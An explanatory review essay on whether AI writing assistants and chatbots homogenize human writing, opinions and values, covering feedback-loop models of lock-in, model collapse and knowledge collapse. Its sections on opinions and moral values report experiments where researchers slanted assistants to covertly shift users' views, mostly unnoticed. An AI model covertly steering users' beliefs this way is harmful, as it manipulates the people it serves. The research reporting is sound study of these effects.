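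The paper's headline figure, a cut in variance of 21 to 50 percent, comes from a controlled test. Sourati and colleagues had three now-obsolete models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Google's Gemini Pro, rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. They asked the models, for example, to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, request and source in their main table. It fell by half when Llama 3 rephrased the stories, but rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Because variance uses squared distances, a cut of 21 to 50 percent means the typical distance from the average shrinks by only 11 to 29 percent.

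In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half of them received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept each one with a keystroke. The researchers didn't tell the model to sound American, but its first suggestion for the favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for the festival it was always Christmas.

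To compare the essays, Agarwal and colleagues used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their lists *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The effect size is *d* = 0.44, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of essays written with suggestions would be more alike than a random pair written without them about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the suggestions had no effect.

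AI suggestions changed the Indian writers' essays more than the Americans'. When only the Indian writers had suggestions, their essays became more similar to unaided American essays by *d* = 0.22, while the Americans' essays became more similar to unaided Indian essays by *d* = 0.12 when only the Americans had them. The difference is small, and the calculations treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although they come from 118 people.

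A second test supports the finding. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6 percent of the essays written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the emails, which don't call for local foods or festivals, suggestions reduced its accuracy from 82.9 to 60 percent. Better grammar does not explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

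Some cultural detail also disappeared. Without suggestions, one participant wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while an essay written with suggestions described family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". It is less clear whether suggestions changed the subjects people chose. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays with suggestions and in none without, and 44 percent of Indian writers picked an Indian public figure with suggestions, compared with 54 percent without. With so few writers, either difference could be due to chance.

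On average, the model supplied 53 percent of the characters in the Indian essays and 42 percent in the American ones, so the essays resembled each other partly because the same model wrote much of both. The experiment does not show that the Indian participants wrote differently later without the model. Even if they did not, readers would still see the more generic description of Diwali, and a later model would be trained on it if the essays entered its training corpus.

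### Opinions after writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured people's writing and their opinions separately, because a writer may accept a suggestion without agreeing with it. The study asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

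People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction (both about *d* = 0.5). Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect was smaller but still clear (*d* = 0.34) among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

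In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effects on attitudes were *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effects on the posts. Judging these people by their posts would therefore overestimate how much their minds had changed. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced.

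Naaman, who co-authored this study and the one on Indian and American writers, continued the work with Sterling Williams-Ceci and others. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. Views shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group, which read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

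The other experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others, and participants' opinions moved towards its positions, compared with the opinions researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

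*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why suggestions affect even people who reject them. Writers using an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluated and elaborated on the assistant's ideas, so a person could reject every suggestion and still spend the whole session thinking about them.

Naaman told Science News that this is "the subtlest of manipulations" (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). But in these experiments, the researchers had slanted the assistant on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues found that when a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions began to follow the participant, so they had to insert a hidden reminder before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such reminder, so it would probably push users toward one view less consistently.

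Naaman's group did not test whether the shifts last. The best evidence on duration comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compares chatbots with human persuaders. Participants were contacted 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again. In the first two studies, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. One conversation with a chatbot therefore has a small lasting effect. People who write with the same assistant every day are influenced repeatedly, but no study has followed them long enough to show whether the effect accumulates.

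### How large the effect is, and what a similarity score misses

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Overall, AI-assisted work was more alike, though the effect was small (*d* = 0.334 in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, 2026). On the same bell-curve assumption as before, AI-assisted work would be the more alike in about 59 percent of random comparisons. Selective publication of positive results does not explain the effect.

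Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that AI users' ideas converged most when they had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. Open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip, produced less convergence. A few studies of published essays and artworks also found a small effect, and a few others found that people's ideas remained more alike after they stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider both results tentative. They also stress that each person's work can improve while the group's work becomes more uniform.

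Many studies in this field measure similarity with embeddings, as Agarwal and colleagues did. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this method by having people rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding scores had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning but only 0.140 with those for form, where 1 is perfect agreement. Matching the answers sentence by sentence did better on meaning, at 0.606.

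They then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using 279 questions and at least 30 answers per model to each. For every measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same question, D_inter is the distance between answers from different models to the same question, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random across all questions and models. If N is 1, two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. If N is 0, their answers to the same question are as far apart as random answers.

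| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The models gave answers with similar meanings but worded and arranged them differently. A study that used only embeddings would have found them nearly interchangeable. Between 2024 and 2026, individual models became more repetitive without becoming more like each other. Distances between answers from the same model shrank on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while distances between answers from different models grew on 14 of 21.

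Qiu and colleagues measured models, so their results do not show what happens to the people who use those models. If different models keep their own styles, a population that uses several of them should converge less in style than one that uses a single model, though it may still converge in content. The weakness of embeddings also affects Sourati and colleagues' claim that the rewritten texts kept their meaning, which they based on embedding scores, 87 percent of them above 0.95. A rewrite that replaced "undocumented" with "illegal" would probably also score very high.

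### When many organisations rely on the same model

A shared model can also make people's lives more alike without changing anyone's words or opinions. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines outcome homogenization as the extent to which particular people or groups get a negative outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject one suitable applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model with the same settings, all three reject the same one in ten.

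A paper tests whether decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, produce more similar outcomes. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, usually more for individuals than for groups. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed results, which depended on how each user had adapted it. The tests are from 2022, before most of the models now in use existed.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than what each organisation would otherwise use. As a simplified example, suppose two employers are looking for the one applicant who suits an unusual job. Each would recognise that person 80 percent of the time by its own judgement, and a shared algorithm would do so 90 percent of the time. The applicant's chance of being recognised by at least one employer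 is 90 percent if both use the algorithm, but 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, if they judge independently.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes such shared systems as bottlenecks that can shut the same people out of many opportunities, and mentions federal agencies that use the same résumé-screening service. The equivalent for value lock-in would be a set of platforms that all filter posts with the same outdated model. A group that had reclaimed a slur would then lose its posts on all of them, and switching from one to another would not help.

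### Likeness of style and sameness of values

Homogenization can happen without value lock-in. If every chatbot adopted a new norm next month and its users followed, people would become more alike, but their values would change faster than before. Evidence that writing is converging therefore does not show that moral values are converging, let alone that they have stopped changing.

Most of the research did not measure values. The podcast study counted words, and Qiu and colleagues compared texts by models. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed participants on Schwartz's ten values, but only to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed, which they did on eight of the ten. They did not examine whether the suggestions changed anyone's values. The experiments by Naaman's group measured attitudes to public issues, some of them moral, such as the death penalty, and found that these attitudes shifted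 in the direction the researchers had chosen.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people at the University of Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the cases again.

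| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot moved judgements in both directions, and they had not moved back after two weeks. But extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The neutral cases would hardly reveal the drift because they started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. However, the sample is small, and the chatbot was trying to persuade. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

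The closest thing to evidence about an ordinary assistant comes from another study by Sourati and colleagues. They trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their texts, then ran them again after models had polished the texts. After GPT-3.5's rewriting, the classifiers more often labelled the writers as Democrats (*d* = 1.35), as older (1.09), as having stronger moral concerns (0.61), as male (0.37) and as less empathic (0.35). These labels describe how a text comes across, and the writers' own values had not changed.

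These shifts only partly support the 2021 argument. The shifts towards older and male authors fit the idea that models favour dominant groups, but the largest shift was towards the Democrats, which is hard to describe as a return to "older, less-inclusive understandings". No study has yet measured whether months of writing with an unslanted assistant change people's moral values, or in which direction.

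## How people and models can entrench each other's beliefs

Experiments on writing assistants and persuasive chatbots measure how a model influences a person. A feedback loop also requires people to influence later models. If this happens on a large scale, retraining on fresh data may not bring a model up to date, because the data will partly repeat the previous model's output.

### Two routes back into later models

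The more visible route is through text that people publish after a model has written it, which developers then collect with the rest of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when models wrote hardly any web text. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

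Generated text is most common on sites that few others link to. It appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent in the least connected group, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Small communities writing in their own words, like the older bloggers in Bender and colleagues' example, are also likely to be in the least connected group. A chatbot-written home page for a dog-walking service does not harm anyone's norms, but a corpus that includes such pages contains a smaller share of text that people wrote unaided. The estimates count pages rather than words, and developers may filter some of these pages out.

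Some of a model's influence returns in human-written text that no AI detector would flag. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article without help, repeating the model's choices in their own words. Chatbots that search the web can pick up such an article without any retraining. In simulations by Graphite, a company that advises businesses on their visibility in AI search, search tools that relied on AI-generated pages became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026).

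The other route is through the ratings that developers use in preference training. Raters use chatbots too, so an earlier model may have shaped what they prefer. In the earlier invented example, an even split among raters left the model's use of the newer phrase at 10 percent. Suppose reading this model's output moves five raters in a hundred to the older phrase, so only 45 percent prefer the newer one. Under the same formula with the weaker penalty, the next model uses the newer phrase 1.5 percent of the time. The developer cannot tell from the ratings that the previous model influenced them.

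### A mathematical model of the loop

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out where such a loop could lead. They use "lock-in" for a state in which some ideas, values or beliefs dominate and persist while the alternatives shrink or vanish. In their mathematical model, *N* agents, which can be people or AI systems, try to estimate an unknown number μ. In every round, each agent measures μ with a random error of variance σ².

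An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements, μ̂. Its confidence in that average is the precision *p*, which equals the number of measurements divided by σ². Its aggregate belief, with mean ν̂ and precision *q*, also includes what it has heard from others. Agents can see each other's aggregate beliefs but not their private ones.

A table of numbers called the trust matrix, *W*, records who listens to whom. Its entry for agents *i* and *j* is the factor by which *i* multiplies *j*'s stated confidence. At 0, agent *i* ignores *j*. At 0.1 it takes a tenth of *j*'s confidence seriously, and at 1 it trusts *j* as much as itself. With one entry per agent in each list of numbers, and *o* for the new measurements, a round changes beliefs as follows:

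p(t+1) = p(t) + 1/σ²

μ̂(t+1) p(t+1) = μ̂(t) p(t) + o(t)/σ²

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

ν̂(t+1) q(t+1) = μ̂(t+1) p(t+1) + W (ν̂(t) q(t))

The first two equations add one measurement to the private belief. In the third, an agent's total confidence is the sum of its private confidence and the discounted confidence of everyone it trusts. The fourth combines the beliefs in the same proportions.

The trouble comes from the terms with *W*. Each agent treats what it hears as independent evidence, although part of it is the agent's own earlier belief coming back. Applying the third equation repeatedly, from a start with no confidence at all, gives

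q(t) = p(t) + W p(t−1) + W² p(t−2) + …

The outcome depends on the spectral radius of *W*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. This is roughly the factor by which repeated multiplication by *W* eventually stretches or shrinks a list of numbers. If it is below 1, the later terms shrink toward zero, confidence grows in step with the evidence, and beliefs converge to the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while private evidence grows only linearly. New measurements soon have almost no influence, so they never correct the errors of the early rounds.

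In a simple case, *N* − 1 users talk only to one AI model. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's confidence, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. Confidence that passes from the users to the AI and back is therefore multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and lock-in occurs when this product exceeds 1. (The spectral radius is its square root.) With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so beliefs converge to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so beliefs lock in. The table sets σ² to 1, so that one unit of confidence corresponds to one measurement.

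| Round | User's own measurements | User's confidence, weights of 0.05 | User's confidence, weights of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 35.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.0 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 20 | 27.0 | 1,048,567 |

By round 20, the 101 agents have made 2,020 measurements in total, yet with weights of 0.2 each user is as confident as if they had seen more than a million. Measurements from the first two rounds make up 75 percent of every user's belief, and still will in round 1,000. With weights of 0.05, those two rounds make up about 10 percent of the belief by round 20, roughly their share of all measurements, and the figure keeps falling.

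The theorem as printed refers to the private mean μ̂, but it has to be read as referring to the aggregate belief ν̂, which is what the proof in the appendix deals with. Read literally, the theorem would mean that μ̂ has no chance of converging to μ above the threshold. But μ̂ is an average of independent measurements, which trust does not affect, so it always converges.

### How wrong a locked-in belief would be

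In this theorem, a "false" belief is any belief that differs from μ, however slightly. In the example with weights of 0.2, the locked-in belief combines early measurements from 100 users, and their independent errors largely cancel out. The belief's typical error is less than a tenth of a single measurement's. A user who ignored the AI and averaged their own measurements would need more than 100 rounds to do as well.

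Lock-in does more damage if the early errors all point the same way, or if the thing people are estimating changes. The mathematical model leaves out change, but we can easily add it by treating the measurements as people's experience of a social norm that changes for everyone after round 4. With weights of 0.2, the first four rounds permanently keep 94 percent of the weight in everyone's belief. With weights of 0.05, their share falls to 21 percent by round 20. Under the higher weights, people's beliefs still mostly reflect the old norm after their experience has changed, which is very like the value lock-in that Bender and colleagues feared.

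Whether real trust exceeds the threshold depends on how it changes with the number of users. With 100 million users, trust weights of just over one ten-thousandth would exceed it. Qiu and colleagues point out that lock-in is still not automatic in large groups, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

If the AI gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), it averages their confidence instead of adding it up. The number of users then cancels out of the product, which leaves λ₂, and beliefs lock in only if users trust the AI more than themselves. The standard reward model in preference training is closer to averaging, because it predicts the share of raters who prefer an answer. A 60 percent majority leads to about the same prediction whether there are a thousand raters or a million. The runaway confidence in the table may therefore be a poor description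 of how chatbots learn from ratings, even if the double counting is real.

### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, with 100 agents all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, or whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. In every round, each agent consulted an "authority" that had access to the group's opinions and was played by the same model. The agent then restated its own opinion in fewer than ten words.

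The researchers had a larger model place each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, their average rose from close to 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds.

The instructions probably pushed the agents towards the extremes. They described the authority as an expert, told the agents not to call the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance, which made it hard for an agent that had moved to a middle position to express it. The simulation also supplied no new evidence after the start, so the agents could learn only from each other.

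Language models are doubtful stand-ins for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and could not identify which comments people found convincing. Agents that concede a little in every round will tend to converge over 200 rounds, whether or not real people would. Pohl and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. The lock-in simulation took its opening statements from Reddit, but after the first round each agent revised its own output.

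For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party site over 12 months. They used language models to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. Their main tests covered the 2.5 percent of concepts that had most to do with morality, politics or religion. They measured how diverse the concepts in users' messages were with

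D = 1 − log(average of T/T_uv) / log(T)

where T is the number of concepts in the tree and T_uv is the size of the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. If every pair has only the whole tree in common, D is 1. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if every pair meets in a branch of 1,000.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues thought that people moving certain tasks from one model to the other would not explain such a large difference on value-laden subjects. The overall trend therefore gives the hypothesis little support.

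Their stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes at that date. For example, diversity might rise by 0.01 a month until a new version arrives, then fall by 0.02 a month. Gradual changes, such as a slowly shifting user base, should not produce such a sudden bend, so the new version is the most obvious explanation. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches with enough data to test, and each bend was statistically significant. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, the result depended on the measure, and one alternative measure showed an upward bend.

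A kink is less convincing in a time series than in most other data. The researchers' equation includes only one event on a given date, but a news story or the start of a school term can fall in the same week. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the results early-stage evidence. A new version of the model also differs from the old one in ability and style, so it could change what people ask about without having learned anything from them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much each version had learned from its users.

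As a further check, they followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for the individual user, date, language and other factors. On the main measure, version changes were again associated with lower diversity, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = .07). If version changes had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur about 7 percent of the time. All six measures showed a decrease, but only two of the decreases were statistically significant.

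Qiu and colleagues called for randomised experiments with people and suggested a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some of its users. Later work on the loop has largely continued to use simulations. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested a remedy for double counting. The researchers trained models to give less weight to reports that repeat an earlier source, then put them through three rounds in which simulated people passed on the model's own conclusions without adding evidence. The training reduced the resulting errors by 65 to 77 percent in a Qwen model and by 79 to 91 percent in Microsoft's Phi. This suggests that developers could weaken the loop if they knew where a report came from, but web text and ratings seldom include that information.

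### From facts to values

The mathematics assumes that there is a true answer and that disagreement comes from measurement error. Moral disagreement often has other sources. Someone who objects to the name most people use for their group isn't making a measurement error, and there may be no μ on which everyone ought to converge. Double counting could still happen, because a person who hears their own opinion back from a chatbot may take it as confirmation. The argument can therefore still predict growing confidence and uniformity about values, but showing that the shared view is mistaken would take a separate moral argument.

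The users in the mathematical model also do not know that the AI has learned from them. Real users could find out, and if they then discounted its opinions, λ₂ would fall. People may also trust a chatbot less on moral questions than on factual ones.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem applies to any group whose members trust one another enough. Suppose 11 friends talk only among themselves, and each gives the other ten a weight of 0.2. The spectral radius is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so their beliefs should lock in as firmly as those of the 100 users and their AI. Yet groups of friends do change their minds, either because they notice when they are hearing the same story again or because something new impresses them more than the equations allow. People who use chatbots may well do the same.

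The WildChat data are a flawed measure of values because they record which topics users raised rather than what they believed. A thousand people who argue about abortion, half on each side, would score lower on diversity than a thousand who mention different issues and agree on all of them. A successful social movement could also lower the score by getting many people to talk about one subject. If MeToo had spread during the year WildChat covers, the increase in conversations about sexual harassment might have looked like lock-in.

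A narrower range of topics could still affect values indirectly. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) connects this narrowing to agenda-setting research, which finds that an issue's prominence influences public attitudes and, through them, political priorities. If chatbots seldom mention an injustice, most of their users may never form an opinion about it.

Qiu and colleagues name some forces that work against lock-in. Models can gain abilities from sources other than people, and people check facts. Users also discover new things to do with a chatbot, which may explain why diversity sometimes rose. Outside sources and fact-checking help less with values. A computer can check a proof and a journalist can check a statistic, but neither can settle whether a word is demeaning. On such questions, people probably correct their beliefs mainly through their own experience and with the help of others who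 can put that experience into words.

### Model collapse and rare views

Model collapse is a failure of the models themselves, and it can happen even if nobody changes their mind. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a language model on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about fourteenth-century architecture with a list of jackrabbits, according to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*. When the researchers kept some of the original data in the training set, the model got only slightly worse.

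When models learn from other models' output, minority views would suffer long before the output turned to nonsense. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues' distinction between early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of its data, and late collapse, in which its output shrinks to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data. A view that appears in only a few texts may be missing from the output that the next model learns from. If so, it cannot return unless somebody adds human text that contains it.

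Common generation settings speed this up. Suppose a newer phrase accounts for 10 percent of uses in the original corpus, and the software slightly favours likely words by raising the odds of each phrase to the power of 1.11. The first model then uses the newer phrase 8 percent of the time. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, that share falls to 2.4 percent after five generations and below 0.2 percent after ten. If half of every training corpus is original human text, the share levels off at about 6.4 percent.

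Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is outside the laboratory. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not occur when developers add generated text to the existing data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that the problem generally persists unless the share of generated text shrinks to zero, and that it is usually worse in larger models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns whether errors grow without limit over many generations, and the second concerns whether a model trained on a mixture of human and generated text can become as accurate as one trained on human text alone. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that keeping the earlier data protects well-behaved statistical models, but not all statistical models.

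Developers keep their older data, so complete collapse looks unlikely. But those data also contain older norms. If a developer relies on text from before 2022 to avoid generated text, the corpus will be more varied but also more dated, and it will contain no writing from a movement that began in 2025.

### Knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson, a researcher at the University of Poitiers, introduced the term "knowledge collapse" in 2024. The Decoder's *To avoid AI-driven "knowledge collapse", humans must actively preserve specialized expertise* describes it as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, together with a decline in the value they see in looking further. In Peterson's simulation, people choose between traditional research and a cheaper AI-assisted method that mostly returns common knowledge. When the AI-assisted method costs 20 percent less, public beliefs end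 up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when there is no discount.

Under this hypothesis, a minority view can stay in every archive and training corpus, yet become something that few people come across and fewer think worth looking for. Unlike the lock-in hypothesis, this one does not require models to learn from the people they influence, although such learning would make the effect worse.

Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a related model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people put less effort into learning because AI already gives them good advice. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the model with a doctor who works through a difficult case, which helps the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. If an AI supplies the answer, the patient still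 benefits but medical knowledge doesn't grow, and in time the AI has less to draw on. Shared knowledge collapses in this model only if people cut back their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

In October 2026, TechRadar published an alarming account of a "vicious cycle", Cawley (2026), in *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*. The research behind it is almost certainly a study led from Copenhagen, which the university had publicised a few days earlier. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and calculated

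D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. The result is an effective number of claims. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4, but if one of them accounts for 70 percent and the others for 10 percent each, the figure drops to about 2.6.

Every model gave a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. The most diverse model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results, so it was 15.7 percent less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly reports that GPT-5 is at least 18.7 percent less varied, which is actually how much more diverse search was than GPT-5. The researchers regard the gap as a minimum because their method probably understates the diversity of search.

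But the study did not observe a cycle, and its trend is the opposite of what a cycle would produce. In every model family except Qwen, newer models generally made more diverse claims than older ones, even as generated text was spreading across the web. Models also gave more diverse answers when they were given search results. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if search results come to consist mostly of generated text.

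Their results on whose knowledge the models use are more worrying for minority views. For topics specific to eight countries, they compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five of the countries, and matched the local version significantly better for none. A person who asks in English about an event in another country will tend to get the account English speakers have written. A model can therefore produce more claims than its predecessor and still leave out the views of the people most directly concerned.

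### Frequent retraining and the balance between groups

Frequent retraining looked like a good remedy for an outdated corpus, but it can strengthen a feedback loop. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied a population in which people repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to, and an AI does the same for everybody. The AI's output changes according to

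a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

where m(t) is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and ρ is the share of its previous output that the AI retains. A low ρ means fast updating. People then mix the AI's output into their own beliefs. If ρ is below a certain threshold, practically no choice of training weights makes the AI an improvement over having no AI across a realistic range of societies. An AI that updates quickly learns from opinions it has only just influenced, whereas a slower one draws on a longer record.

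Acemoglu and colleagues judge the outcome by how closely the final consensus matches the unweighted average of everyone's initial beliefs. This suits values better than comparison with a hidden true answer, because it can be read as a test of whether each person's opinion counts equally. However, their mathematical model is limited when applied to values because everyone in it always ends up agreeing, with or without AI, and no large society has reached such agreement on moral questions.

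Even without AI, a majority gets more than its share of influence when groups keep to themselves. Suppose a majority is three times the size of a minority, and people are four times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. The majority makes up 75 percent of the population, but its initial beliefs get 85 percent of the weight in the consensus. With almost complete separation, the figure approaches 90 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI's training gives the majority's beliefs more than 90 percent of the weight, the AI always makes the outcome worse, and more so as the groups become more separate.

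The obvious correction is to give minority beliefs extra weight in training, but this does not always help. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately separated. If the groups mix freely, it overcorrects. If they hardly talk to each other, it also does more harm than good, because the majority has too little contact with the minority to offset the AI's bias. A developer would need to know how divided a society is before deciding how much weight to add.

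In this theory, several specialised AIs do better than one general AI. Beliefs about every topic improve, compared with having no AI, when each AI learns about a single topic from the people with first-hand knowledge of it and those people rely on that AI more than others do. Replacing the specialised AIs with one general AI makes beliefs about at least one topic worse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with language models that learned from one another's output. Over the long run, a varied set of models maintained its performance better than a single dominant model, and this advantage grew with larger models and more data.

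## Language in social movements and what models may do to it

The last step in Bender and colleagues' argument is that social movements would find it harder to change norms if models kept older language in circulation. Activists frame problems, name experiences that had no name and reclaim slurs, and a model could interfere with any of these.

### Framing, naming and reclaiming

Sociologists took the idea of a frame from Erving Goffman, for whom it meant the mental schemes people use to recognise and label events. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) review how movements build frames to win supporters and discourage opponents. Activists have to agree on what is wrong and who is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act. They often disagree about who is to blame. In the 1980s, peace groups all feared nuclear war but variously blamed runaway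 technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the Soviet Union and the United States.

Activists usually create a new frame by connecting events that people already know about, rather than by adding new facts. A developer may therefore find a frame harder to search for in a corpus than a new term such as "undocumented immigrants", because no single phrase marks the idea that, for example, several police shootings are connected.

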